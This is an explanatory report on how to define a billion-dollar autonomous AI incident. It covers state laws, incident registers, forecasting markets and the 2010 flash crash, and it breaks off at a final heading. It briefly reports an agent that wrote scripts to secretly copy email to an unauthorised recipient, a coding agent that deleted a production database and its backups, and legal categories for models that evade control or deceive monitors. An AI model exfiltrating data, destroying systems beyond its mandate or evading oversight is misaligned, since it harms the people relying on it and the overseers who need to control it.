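# Billion-dollar autonomous AI incidents: what would count and what has come close

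## What the question asks: the system, its autonomy, the event and the loss

A billion-dollar autonomous AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes at least $1 billion of loss through an action that no person chose or approved. The subject has become practical because companies now let AI systems send messages, set prices, place orders and run commands on live servers. Whether such an incident has already happened depends on several things that people often leave vague: what counts as an AI system, when an action is the system's own, where one event ends, which losses to include, and how much of the total the action caused.

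The billion-dollar threshold is a convention, since a loss of $1.1 billion is not different in kind from one of $900 million. But lawmakers and forecasters already use it. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes the figure in its definition of a "catastrophic risk" from the largest AI models, as does the California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Questions on forecasting websites also use it, including Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* and Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*.

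Losses of this size are not rare in computing, so size alone will not identify the incidents in question. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports estimates by the Anderson Economic Group, an advisory firm, for two failures in the same week of November 2026. The firm put the losses at roughly $7 billion for a worldwide outage of Microsoft's email and office services and $1.9 billion for a halt to flights across the United States. Both figures come from one firm, and workers probably made up part of the lost time later.

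### Five tests

A case must pass all five tests in this report's working definition. The tests overlap with the laws and the forecasting questions but do not exactly match any of them.

1. System: an AI system took the harmful action. Software that only followed rules written by people does not qualify.
2. Autonomy: no person chose or approved the action before it took effect, and nobody intended the harm.
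3. Event: the loss came from one incident, meaning one event or one chain of events with a common trigger, and not from years of separate errors.
4. Loss: at least $1 billion of realised direct loss remains after recoveries and transfers come off.
5. Cause: the loss would not have happened without the action, and no later human choice explains most of it.

An incident also requires actual harm. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its AI agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. An agent is an AI model set up to carry out actions itself, such as running commands or making payments. This was a near miss because the agent never ran the scripts.

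### What makes it an AI system

An AI system is software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. New York and California define an AI model in almost the same words. A spam filter that has learned from old messages which new ones look suspicious is an AI system, but a filter that blocks every message containing a word on a list is not.

The Microsoft outage shows how much can go wrong without any inference. In its post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) traced the failure to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that handle traffic to users' mailboxes. Three ordinary conditions coincided on 12 November: maintenance had cut capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service moved onto the same gateways, and North American use reached its peak. Servers stopped responding, the service automatically moved their traffic to the servers still working, and those overloaded in turn. The rerouting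 spread the damage and nobody had to approve it, so the outage was autonomous in a loose sense. But International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the cause was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". If the company is right, this $7 billion event fails the system test.

Markwayne Mullin, the US Homeland Security Secretary, told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact suspected superintelligence was behind the November failures. International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports the remark but adds that investigations pointed to technical faults instead. In the case of the halted flights, the fault was in a router installation. A secondhand suspicion does not pass the system test, which requires evidence, such as logs, that an AI model produced the harmful output.

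Many real systems combine a model's inference with fixed rules. For example, a model estimates what a house or a share is worth, and a fixed rule then buys whenever the asking price is lower than the estimate. Such a system should qualify if a wrong estimate from the model caused the harm, but not if the estimate was right and somebody had written the buying rule backwards.

This line excludes some very large software failures, and anyone interested only in total damage would draw it elsewhere. It is worth keeping because when a program follows a written rule, somebody decided what it should do in that situation, even if nobody foresaw the situation arising. When a model infers its output, no one wrote the harmful step, and a careful reader of the code could not have found it beforehand.

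### Approving, interrupting and being absent

Because someone always chooses to deploy the system, the autonomy test applies to the particular harmful action, not to the decision to deploy. A manager who authorises an agent to buy components has not approved every purchase it makes. A purchase counts as approved only if a person saw that specific order, including its amount and supplier, and let it go ahead.

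Such an action can have one of three levels of human oversight. In the first, which engineers call a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. If that person approves the order that ruins the company, the case fails the autonomy test, even if an AI system proposed the order and wrote the justification for it. In the second, a person watches and can interrupt actions but does not have to approve them, so a harmful action can pass the test. In the third, nobody is watching, because the system runs overnight or the company has assigned no one to it, and a harmful action can also pass.

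The working definition counts a click as approval, even from an employee who approves hundreds of actions an hour without reading them, because a log can show whether somebody clicked but not whether they thought about it. A company could therefore have any loss classed as a human decision by adding an approval button. The two state laws avoid this with the phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but that leaves room for dispute about what "meaningful" means.

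When a person can only interrupt an AI system, having time to act matters more than having the authority to. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* retells two small cases from an executive at Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. At a large US retailer, an AI tool with a mistake in its instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. At a consumer electronics company, a mistaken prompt put a flagship device on sale at an 85% discount for three hours. The company corrected the price, but more than 700 customers had already ordered.

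Whether the discount was autonomous depends on the prompt. If the employee typed the wrong price, the system carried out a person's mistake. If the employee asked for a competitive price, the system set the 85% discount without anyone choosing it. Investigators need the prompt to tell which happened, and companies rarely publish it.

It is uncertain how many firms keep a person in a position to approve or interrupt what an AI system does. Cognizant's *The fastest way to scale AI agents* (2026) reports a survey of people who manage technology spending at companies in the United States, Britain and India. Only 46% of the organisations had defined, for most of their workflows, a point at which a person steps in, and 32% had a safeguard that automatically stops an agent stuck repeating itself. Cognizant sells AI services to companies like these, so the figures deserve some caution.

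Autonomous action is a weaker condition than loss of control. According to Hindustan Times, the September 2026 report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI uses "loss of control" to mean a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. An agent that anybody could have switched off, but nobody did, can cause an autonomous incident without loss of control in that sense.

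The requirement that nobody intended the harm excludes attacks. Criminals who release an AI agent to empty bank accounts intend the theft, even if they choose none of the agent's individual steps.

None of this settles who should be held responsible for the loss. A person can be responsible for an action that no one approved, and business leaders disagree about whom to blame. In a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, described by Entrepreneur, about a quarter blamed the employee using the AI system, another quarter blamed that employee's manager, and a similar share blamed the company's risk team. Around 10% blamed the vendor.

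### One event

A single incident can include thousands of harmful actions if they share a trigger, such as 40,000 bad orders that a trading model places in an hour because of one false news report. If a loan-scoring model misjudges 40,000 applicants over five years, those errors are not a single incident, because a different applicant's data triggered each one.

The trigger must be a specific occurrence, such as a message, an update or a surge in traffic. A standing defect does not count, because every error a faulty system ever made would then merge into one event. In the Microsoft case, the company traced the defect to an update in July 2026, according to International Business Times Australia, but the event began in November, when the load rose. Standing defects are also excluded because, when errors accumulate over years, people have many chances to notice them and stop the system, so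 continuing to run it becomes increasingly a human decision.

Under the same limit, losses from separate events cannot be added together, even if the events happen close in time. The Microsoft outage and the halted flights fell within two days of each other but had separate causes, so their combined $8.9 billion is the cost of two events.

### Which losses count

Alfi and Cone (2026) say in *Mapping the unknown* that nobody knows what AI incidents cost because no one tracks and measures them consistently. Their employer, Oxford Economics, has drafted a scheme for the US financial industry that separates direct from indirect costs, but has not yet tested it with people in the industry. A dollar threshold requires a finer division of costs.

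| Kind of loss | Meaning | Example | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | Money, property or business lost because of the action itself, including repair | An agent deletes a retailer's order database; the retailer rebuilds it and loses a week of sales | Yes |
| Consequential loss | Later costs that depend on reactions to the incident | A regulator fines the retailer and withdraws a permit | No |
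| Transfer | Money that one party loses and another gains | A trading program sells shares too cheaply, and the buyers keep the difference | No |
| Equity loss | A fall in the market value of a company's shares | The retailer's shares lose a third of their value on the news | No |

Insurers use narrower headings that mostly fit the first row. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, lists what a victim's cyber policy might cover after an attack by an AI agent: incident response, data restoration, business interruption and possibly third-party claims. The first three are direct losses, but third-party claims can be counted twice. If the retailer's failure costs a supplier $10 million and the retailer then compensates the supplier, the total loss is still $10 million, because the payment only moves the loss from the supplier to the retailer.

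Equity loss does not count, for a similar reason. A share price reflects the earnings investors expect, so a fall already includes their estimate of repair costs, fines and lost customers. Adding the fall to those costs would count them twice. Share prices also move with market sentiment, and a fall can reverse within days. New York's law also excludes equity loss.

Excluding transfers is the most contestable choice in the definition. It suits trading errors, where one firm's loss is another's gain, but it fits other cases less well. If an agent pays $2 billion into the wrong account and the recipient keeps the money, the payer may be ruined, yet the net loss to society is close to zero. The state laws expressly cover theft by an AI model, which is a transfer, and the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, gives a market crash in which "billions of dollars transfer between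 parties" as an example of an incident. The case for counting only net losses is that the threshold would otherwise measure how much money changed hands, which in financial markets is enormous on any ordinary day. Where the gross and net figures fall on opposite sides of $1 billion, a fair account has to give both.

The loss must also have occurred, so forecasts do not count. One example is a warning from Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. He said in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, as International Business Times UK reports. Deaths do not add to the total either, although Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each one as $10 million of damage. Because the threshold measures only money, a disaster can kill many people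 and still fall below it, which makes the threshold a poor guide to severity.

### Cause

A but-for cause is a factor without which the loss would not have happened. An AI system's action meets this test if removing that action, and leaving everything else unchanged, would have prevented the loss.

The but-for test alone admits too many causes. By Microsoft's account, its outage required both a defect and a particular combination of maintenance, rerouted traffic and peak demand, so several factors could each be considered a but-for cause of the same $7 billion. The decision to buy the system is likewise a but-for cause of every AI incident. The second half of the cause test therefore considers intervening choices, the human decisions made between the system's action and the loss. Suppose an agent corrupts a division's customer records and the repair costs $200 million. The board, which had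 long doubted the division, then closes it and writes off $1.5 billion. Without the agent's error the board might have waited, so the error may well be a but-for cause of the whole $1.7 billion. But the board's choice explains most of that loss, so the case fails the second half of the test.

A system's action can still be the cause of a loss when a human decision comes between them. If engineers disconnect servers to contain the damage, the action made the shutdown necessary, so its cost counts as part of the incident. Many decisions fall between emergency containment and a free business decision. For those, lawyers have other rules of causation and sometimes divide a loss by share.

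### A purchasing agent

An invented case illustrates all five tests. A manufacturer gives an AI agent authority to buy electronic components and tells it never to let the factory run short. One night a supplier emails to say that a single part will be delayed. The agent infers a general shortage and, before morning, commits the firm to $1.3 billion of binding contracts with 40 suppliers. The firm takes delivery, cannot use the parts, and resells them for $500 million.

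The case clearly passes the system test because no one had written a rule that a delay to one part calls for buying everything. It also clearly passes the autonomy test, since the purchasing manager had approved the agent's authority but saw none of the orders, nobody was on duty to interrupt, and nobody wished the firm harm. The 40 contracts count as one event because a single email triggered them all. The case passes the cause test because there would have been no debt without the orders, and the main human choice that followed, the resale, reduced the loss. If the managers had instead gambled on rising prices, held the parts for a year and sold them for less, the additional loss would have been attributed to them.

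The remaining test is the size of the loss. The case passes on the gross loss of $1.3 billion but fails once the resale is counted, because the firm then lost only $800 million. That figure is an upper limit, since any profit the 40 suppliers made on the orders is a transfer and must also be subtracted. If the suppliers had made no profit, the case would have passed with a resale of $300 million or less, even though the agent's conduct that night would have been the same.

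## How laws, incident registers and forecasting questions draw the line

The two state laws that use the billion-dollar figure, California's and New York's, would not cover the purchasing agent, even on its gross loss of $1.3 billion. Both apply the figure to a short list of dangerous conduct that does not include ordering too many parts. Other definitions set very different thresholds. Banks in the European Union must report some computer failures that cost them €100,000, while OpenAI has reserved the term "severe harm" for damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

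### The definition in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in January 2026, is a replacement text for New York's RAISE Act. It copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and has a start date of 1 January 2027.

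Both laws apply only to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A model that prices houses or trades shares normally takes far less computation to train, so neither law covers it, whatever damage it does. The working definition sets no minimum for training computation.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or property losses and damage exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

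- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Help with a weapon normally involves a person who wants to do harm, so such a case would fail the working definition's autonomy test. The other two kinds of conduct are closer to an autonomous incident, but an AI agent's expensive mistake may fit neither.

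If an agent with legitimate access to a company's servers misread a request and deleted records worth $2 billion, the loss would probably fall outside both laws. Neither law defines "cyberattack", and the word does not ordinarily describe an employee, human or artificial, who uses access the employer provided. Deleting records is not theft, which in any case usually requires an intention to deprive the owner, and nobody knows how to establish that intention in a model. The agent might have evaded its user's control if it had first disabled a safeguard, but not if it simply misunderstood. California's legislators did have accidents in mind, since their findings mention catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", but their definition covers only malfunctions that look like a crime, an attack or an escape from control.

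Both texts also leave "single incident" undefined. If copies of one agent stole from 1,000 companies over a month, a court would have to decide whether that was one incident or 1,000.

Both laws require a weaker causal link than the working definition does. A model can "materially contribute" to a loss without being its main cause, so a case could qualify even if a later human decision explained most of the damage. Both laws exclude harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute, but neither sets a minimum share for a material contribution. Under section 1427 of the New York law, a large developer remains free to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible. SB 53 has no matching clause. Both laws also exclude risks from information that was already public and from lawful federal government activity, so an accident with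 a military system that the government used lawfully would not count, however large the loss.

### From a risk to a reportable incident

The laws define catastrophic risk, so they cover harm that has already happened through a reporting requirement. Developers must report any "critical safety incident", which includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. California allows 15 days from discovery and New York allows 72 hours. Because a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable, a developer could argue that this category doesn't cover a loss nobody could have foreseen.

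Loss of control is a separate category, but it applies only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of property without hurting anyone, the incident would not count as a loss of control, and the damage would be too small to count as a catastrophe. The developer would have to report it only if it fit another category, such as the one for models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring. The billion-dollar threshold therefore matters most for incidents that cause only financial loss.

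California's and New York's laws penalize developers for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements and breaking their own safety plans. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires a developer to pay for the damage when an incident crosses the line, and New York's also rules out private lawsuits based on violations of the act.

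### Property, lost business and equity

Both laws define property as "tangible or intangible", which would include data and software as well as buildings. It is less clear whether they cover lost business. If a retailer's order system fails for a week, a court might hesitate to call the lost sales property, but the working definition counts them as direct loss. Lost business can be most of the cost of an outage, so this difference could determine whether an outage counts.

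Under section 1423 of New York's text, "loss of value of equity" does not count as damage to or loss of property. California has the same rule in section 22757.16 of its Business and Professions Code and repeats it for its whistleblower protections in section 1107.2 of its Labor Code. If a model's error cost a company $50 million to repair and its shares lost $5 billion in value, at most $50 million would count in either state. The exclusion concerns a fall in value, so it presumably would not apply if a model stole the shares.

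Theft produces a larger loss under the state laws than under the working definition, because the laws don't subtract the thief's gain. A model that stole $1.2 billion would exceed the threshold even though most of the money had only been transferred.

### How the threshold reached a billion

California's first attempt, SB 1047, set the threshold at $500 million in damage. The early version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed covered damage on that scale from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Any crime would have counted, whereas SB 53 names four. Under SB 1047, a harm also had to be one that would have been significantly more difficult to cause without such a model.

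SB 1047 would also have imposed heavier obligations. According to the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a later version required anyone training a model with at least $100 million of computing to have a safety plan under which the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damages. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The original RAISE bill, introduced in New York in 2025, doubled the sum. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the bill also prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Its replacement requires developers to disclose and manage their risks.

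The replacement lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to just over 50 and left the dollar threshold almost unchanged, but it narrowed the conduct it covers in two ways that matter for accidents.

As Hunton summarised it, the original text covered autonomous conduct by a model that would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human committed it. New York treats some reckless damage to other people's property as a crime, so an agent that recklessly wiped another company's servers might have qualified. The four crimes in the replacement do not include damage to property.

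The other change is that the original required only "no meaningful human intervention", while the replacement also requires no meaningful oversight or supervision. If a technician watched an agent attentively but failed to stop it in time, the case could have met the original autonomy condition because nobody intervened. It would probably fail the new one because there was arguably meaningful oversight. It passes the working definition because the technician approved nothing.

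### Registers and reporting rules

Most official definitions of an AI incident have no minimum loss. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a single death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition also has no autonomy test, because "indirectly" covers cases in which a person approved what the system proposed.

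The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a similar list of harms but also counts a "series of events" as an incident. Errors that a faulty system made over five years could therefore count as one incident under the OECD's definition, although they fail the event test in the working definition.

The OECD also runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. One entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), concerns a small company that provides software to rental businesses. The monitor classes the case as an incident because the agent's autonomous deletion directly harmed the company and its customers. The entry, whose summary is labelled AI-generated, records a 30-hour outage but gives no dollar value for it. A register like this can show that agents cause harm on their own, but not how often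 the harm is large, because it records small and large losses in the same way.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, does have a monetary threshold. A firm must generally treat a computer failure as major if it affects critical services and meets at least two of several other criteria. One is costs and losses above €100,000, roughly a ten-thousandth of the billion-dollar line. Others include the number of clients affected and the length of the disruption. The loss total includes stolen funds, compensation to customers and lost revenue, so it mixes direct losses with transfers. DORA also allows small failures with the same apparent root cause to be counted together if they recur within six months, which the event test in the working definition rules out. The threshold applies to any IT failure, whether or not an AI system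 was involved.

At the other extreme, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company's policy for deciding which capabilities need special safeguards, defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An incident that cost $5 billion would be one of the most expensive computer failures on record but would fall far below that economic threshold.

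These thresholds differ so widely because they serve different purposes. A financial supervisor wants to hear about a failure while it is still small enough to contain, whereas a company deciding whether to hold back a product needs a threshold it will rarely cross. The thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall between the two, and neither law was written to count past accidents.

### What the forecasting questions would accept

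People who write forecasting questions have to decide whether a particular event counts, because someone will eventually resolve the question as Yes or No. Several have written rules for the awkward cases that the laws leave open.

They agree most closely about human approval. Manifold's question on damage to a major company gained a condition after a reader asked about an AI coding tool that introduces a billion-dollar bug. The damage counts if the agent deploys the code alone, but not if a person approves and deploys it. Damage also doesn't count if a person carries out an agent's harmful suggestion.

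Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who works on the security of machine learning, proposed a similar rule based on fault. His question, which a user copied to the site as Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, requires the AI system to be the primary cause, meaning legally or morally at fault. If an AI system designs a bridge, nobody reviews the design and the bridge collapses, the system is at fault. If an engineer reviews the design and signs it off, knowing that the system makes mistakes, the engineer is at fault. In the introduction to his questionnaire, *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) used "AI system" to mean one that works without human input. His rule is close to the working definition, except that he expects a human to review the system's output, whereas a click is enough under the working definition.

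Two forecasting questions treat human negligence in opposite ways. A Metaculus question asks about an AI malfunction before 2032 that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to one forecaster's summary of its criteria, the AI system must behave unexpectedly, and the event does not count if it was caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. A Manifold question asks about an AI incident with 100 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A trader asked its creator about a very similar case, in which people did not check on the AI regularly even though a contract required it. The creator replied that this sounded like "a clear YES".

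If a night-shift supervisor fell asleep and an agent destroyed $3 billion of data, one question would resolve No and the other Yes. An exclusion for negligence is also hard to limit and might rule out every case, since someone could nearly always have watched more closely.

The questions also differ on intent. The $1 billion question counts an event if a person tells an AI system to cause a disaster and leaves the planning to it. The company question excludes any agent that someone deployed to do damage, whether that person was an outside hacker or a disgruntled employee. Only the company question matches the working definition here.

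The company question requires the system to be a language model or something similar that can execute commands. The $1 billion question requires a "sufficiently advanced" model and excludes traditional software bugs and simple models with one narrow purpose, such as speech recognition. A statistical model that prices houses would probably fail that condition, although it is an AI system under the working definition and the wording of both state laws.

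Two forecasting questions add together harm from separate events, which a single-event rule would not allow. Carlini's question counts all the harm an AI system causes within three days, so it would combine at-fault deaths from separate self-driving car crashes in that period. Another Manifold question, on deaths that people blame on AI, counts the total deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars over many years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers.

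The definitions differ most on whether a fall in share value counts. The $1 billion question excludes a fall in a company's shares after its AI says something embarrassing, and a temporary market crash in which one side's loss is the other's gain. The company question counts damage with a clear value above $1 billion, bankruptcy, or a fall of at least 50% in the company's market value. The company need only be worth more than $10 billion beforehand, so an error that cost very little to repair could qualify by causing a $5 billion fall in share value, though it would not qualify under either state law.

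### The odds

Metaculus combines the probabilities that its users submit. On Manifold, people use play money to trade shares in an outcome, and the share price serves as the probability.

| Question | Date of odds | Chance | People taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, before 2032 | October 2025 | 80% | 141 |
| Metaculus: the same with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | October 2025 | 40% | 41 |
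| Manifold: AI incident with $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths, by the end of 2026 | October 2025 | 25% | about 70 |
| Manifold: the same, by the end of 2030 | October 2025 | 71% | about 70 |
| Manifold, Carlini's question: at least $1 billion or 1,000 deaths within three days, by 2027 | December 2025 | 15% | 3 |
| Manifold: serious damage to a major company from an AI agent in 2026 | April 2026 | 21% | 7 |

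Both Metaculus figures had risen. Metaculus put the chance of the smaller disaster at 75% when it had 135 forecasts, and the chance of the larger one at 25% when 36 people had answered. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) noted the same figure for the larger disaster in October 2024.

Manifold traders, by contrast, lowered their estimate of the chance of a qualifying incident by the end of 2026, from 34% in April 2025 to 25% six months later. They put the chance by the end of 2030 at 71% both times, so they evidently came to expect an incident later than they had before.

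In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The 84 forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it resolved No in January 2025. The question was about attacks, which people usually intend, and a Yes required both an infrastructure disaster and wide agreement on its cause. The result is therefore weak evidence about accidents with AI agents, which companies had barely begun to use at the time.

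### Why the odds cannot be compared

The 80% on Metaculus is the forecast chance that a malfunction either kills 100 people or causes a billion-dollar loss. A single airliner crash could kill that many, and the question would then resolve Yes even if the financial damage was modest. Nearly all these questions accept either deaths or financial damage, but the ratio between the two thresholds varies widely. Dividing the dollar threshold by the number of deaths gives $1 million per death in Carlini's question, $10 million in the smaller Metaculus question and $200 million in the larger one. The higher the figure, the more likely it is that the death threshold will be met long before the dollar threshold. The larger Metaculus question, which sets its dollar threshold at $200 billion, is therefore mostly a forecast of whether a malfunction will kill 1,000 people.

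Some questions also cover only 2026, while others run to the end of 2031. Metaculus uses 2021 prices, so its $1 billion is worth roughly $1.2 billion in 2026. The creator of Manifold's $1 billion question intends to void any year that has only borderline cases, which would return the traders' stakes. The price therefore reflects the chance of a Yes if the creator does not void the year, and borderline cases are likely.

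Some of the markets also have too few traders to trust. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* concerns damage above $100 million in 2026. Its 26 traders gave a 25% chance in May 2026, barely more than the 21% that seven traders had given a month earlier on the company question, which has a $1 billion threshold. A yes on the company question would not guarantee a yes on the other, since a fall in share value can settle it without any loss of control. Even so, a tenfold difference in the threshold should produce a gap of more than four percentage points.

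In the market on Carlini's question, three traders gave a 64% chance that the worst AI incident would cause less than $100 million in damage or 100 deaths, yet the average implied by their bets was $142 billion or 142,000 deaths. Nearly all of that average comes from the 5% chance they placed on the top band, $100 billion or more. The lower bands together contribute less than $6 billion. One small bet on the top band could therefore move the average by tens of billions of dollars.

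Manifold describes its markets as very well calibrated, with forecasts on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. That average covers subjects such as sport and elections, where results come in constantly and traders can learn from them. No comparable record exists for billion-dollar autonomous AI incidents, since such an incident may never have happened.

Forecasters tend to be too sure. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) examined the answers to his 30 questions about AI, many of which asked respondents for a range they were 90% certain would contain the result. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, and he found similar overconfidence throughout. Experienced forecasters also disagree widely. Six members of Samotsvety gave estimates from 1% to 40% for the risk of an AI catastrophe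 large enough to be a possible precursor to human extinction.

The odds are still useful for tracking how opinion changes on a single question, because the wording stays fixed. They also show that many people who think about the subject expect a very harmful AI incident within a few years. But none of the odds from the two sites is newer than May 2026, and none of the questions includes all five tests of the working definition.

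The table below sets the definitions against those tests.

| Definition | System | Autonomy | Event | Loss | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working definition | Any AI system | Nobody approved the action or intended harm | One event or chain with a common trigger | At least $1 billion, direct and net | But-for cause, and no later human choice explains most of the loss |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Model trained with over 10^26 operations | Explicit only for cyberattacks and four crimes | Single incident, undefined | Over $1 billion of property, excluding equity loss, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Material contribution |
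| Original RAISE bill | Large developer's frontier model | No meaningful human intervention, except for weapons | No single-event condition | $1 billion, or 100 people killed or seriously injured | Caused or materially enabled |
| SB 1047, early version | Large AI model | Explicit only for criminal conduct by the model | No single-event condition | $500 million, or mass casualties from weapons | Significantly harder to cause without the model |
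| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Any AI system | None | An incident or malfunction | No minimum | Direct or indirect |
| OECD, "AI incident" | Any AI system | None | An event or a series of events | No minimum | Direct or indirect |
| DORA, "major incident" | Any information technology | None | Repeated failures with one root cause can count together | €100,000, as one of several criteria | No AI involvement needed |
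| OpenAI, "severe harm" | OpenAI's advanced models | None | No single-event condition | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or thousands killed or gravely injured | No separate test |
| Metaculus, AI malfunction | AI system that behaves unexpectedly | No deliberate orders and no human negligence | One event | $1 billion in 2021 prices, or 100 deaths | The malfunction set off the event |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 deaths | Advanced AI, not a simple narrow model | A person may order the disaster but not plan it | Single event | $1 billion, with each death counted as $10 million | Would not have happened without the AI |
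| Manifold, company damage | AI agent that can run commands or code | No human approved the harmful step or intended harm | One incident in 2026 | Over $1 billion, bankruptcy, or a 50% fall in market value | Agent's action is the primary cause |
| Manifold, Carlini's question | AI system working without human input | No human reviewed and signed off | Everything within three days | Bands from under $100 million to over $100 billion, or equivalent deaths | System is the primary cause, legally or morally |

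## Trading software: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

Trading firms let software act without human approval long before AI agents existed. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, a software error at Knight Capital, a large American broker, cost the firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither case meets the working definition. In both, the programs that investigators blamed followed rules written by people, and most of the money lost went to the traders on the other side.

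### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The federal regulators of futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) respectively, investigated the crash. Their staff published the results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The Can Turtles Fly blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces most of the report's executive summary and much of a New York Times article about it.

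Markets were already nervous that day because of the European debt crisis. Buyers were also becoming scarce for E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Officials identified it to the New York Times as Waddell & Reed. The company used a selling algorithm supplied by Barclays and chose the settings itself. Each minute, the algorithm aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. It sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time,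 and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

A volume rule works well only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell quickly and avoid holding much for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total, a third of the market's volume. The algorithm responded to the extra volume by selling faster, and the price fell about 3%.

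With few other buyers left, the fast traders began selling to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Each trade still added to the volume that the selling algorithm was following. Standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers came back, and the price began to recover. The algorithm carried on until about 2:51 and sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising.

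By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Traders who profit from price gaps between markets had been buying the cheap futures and selling shares, which pushed share prices down too. The sudden fall triggered automatic pauses in the systems of firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell all day, and staff had to decide whether to resume. Many firms reduced their offers or withdrew. Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, said in a speech that October, *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), that staff interviewed for it had been unable to tell whether prices were really moving that fast or their data was faulty. Shares in Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, were down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next.

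Some shares had no real offers left, so orders to buy or sell at any price were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers that dealers post only because they must always quote a price. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. By about 3:00 p.m. most prices had returned to normal, and the main indices closed about 3% down. That evening the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel every trade made at least 60% above or below the security's 2:40 p.m. price. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

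### What happened to the trillion dollars

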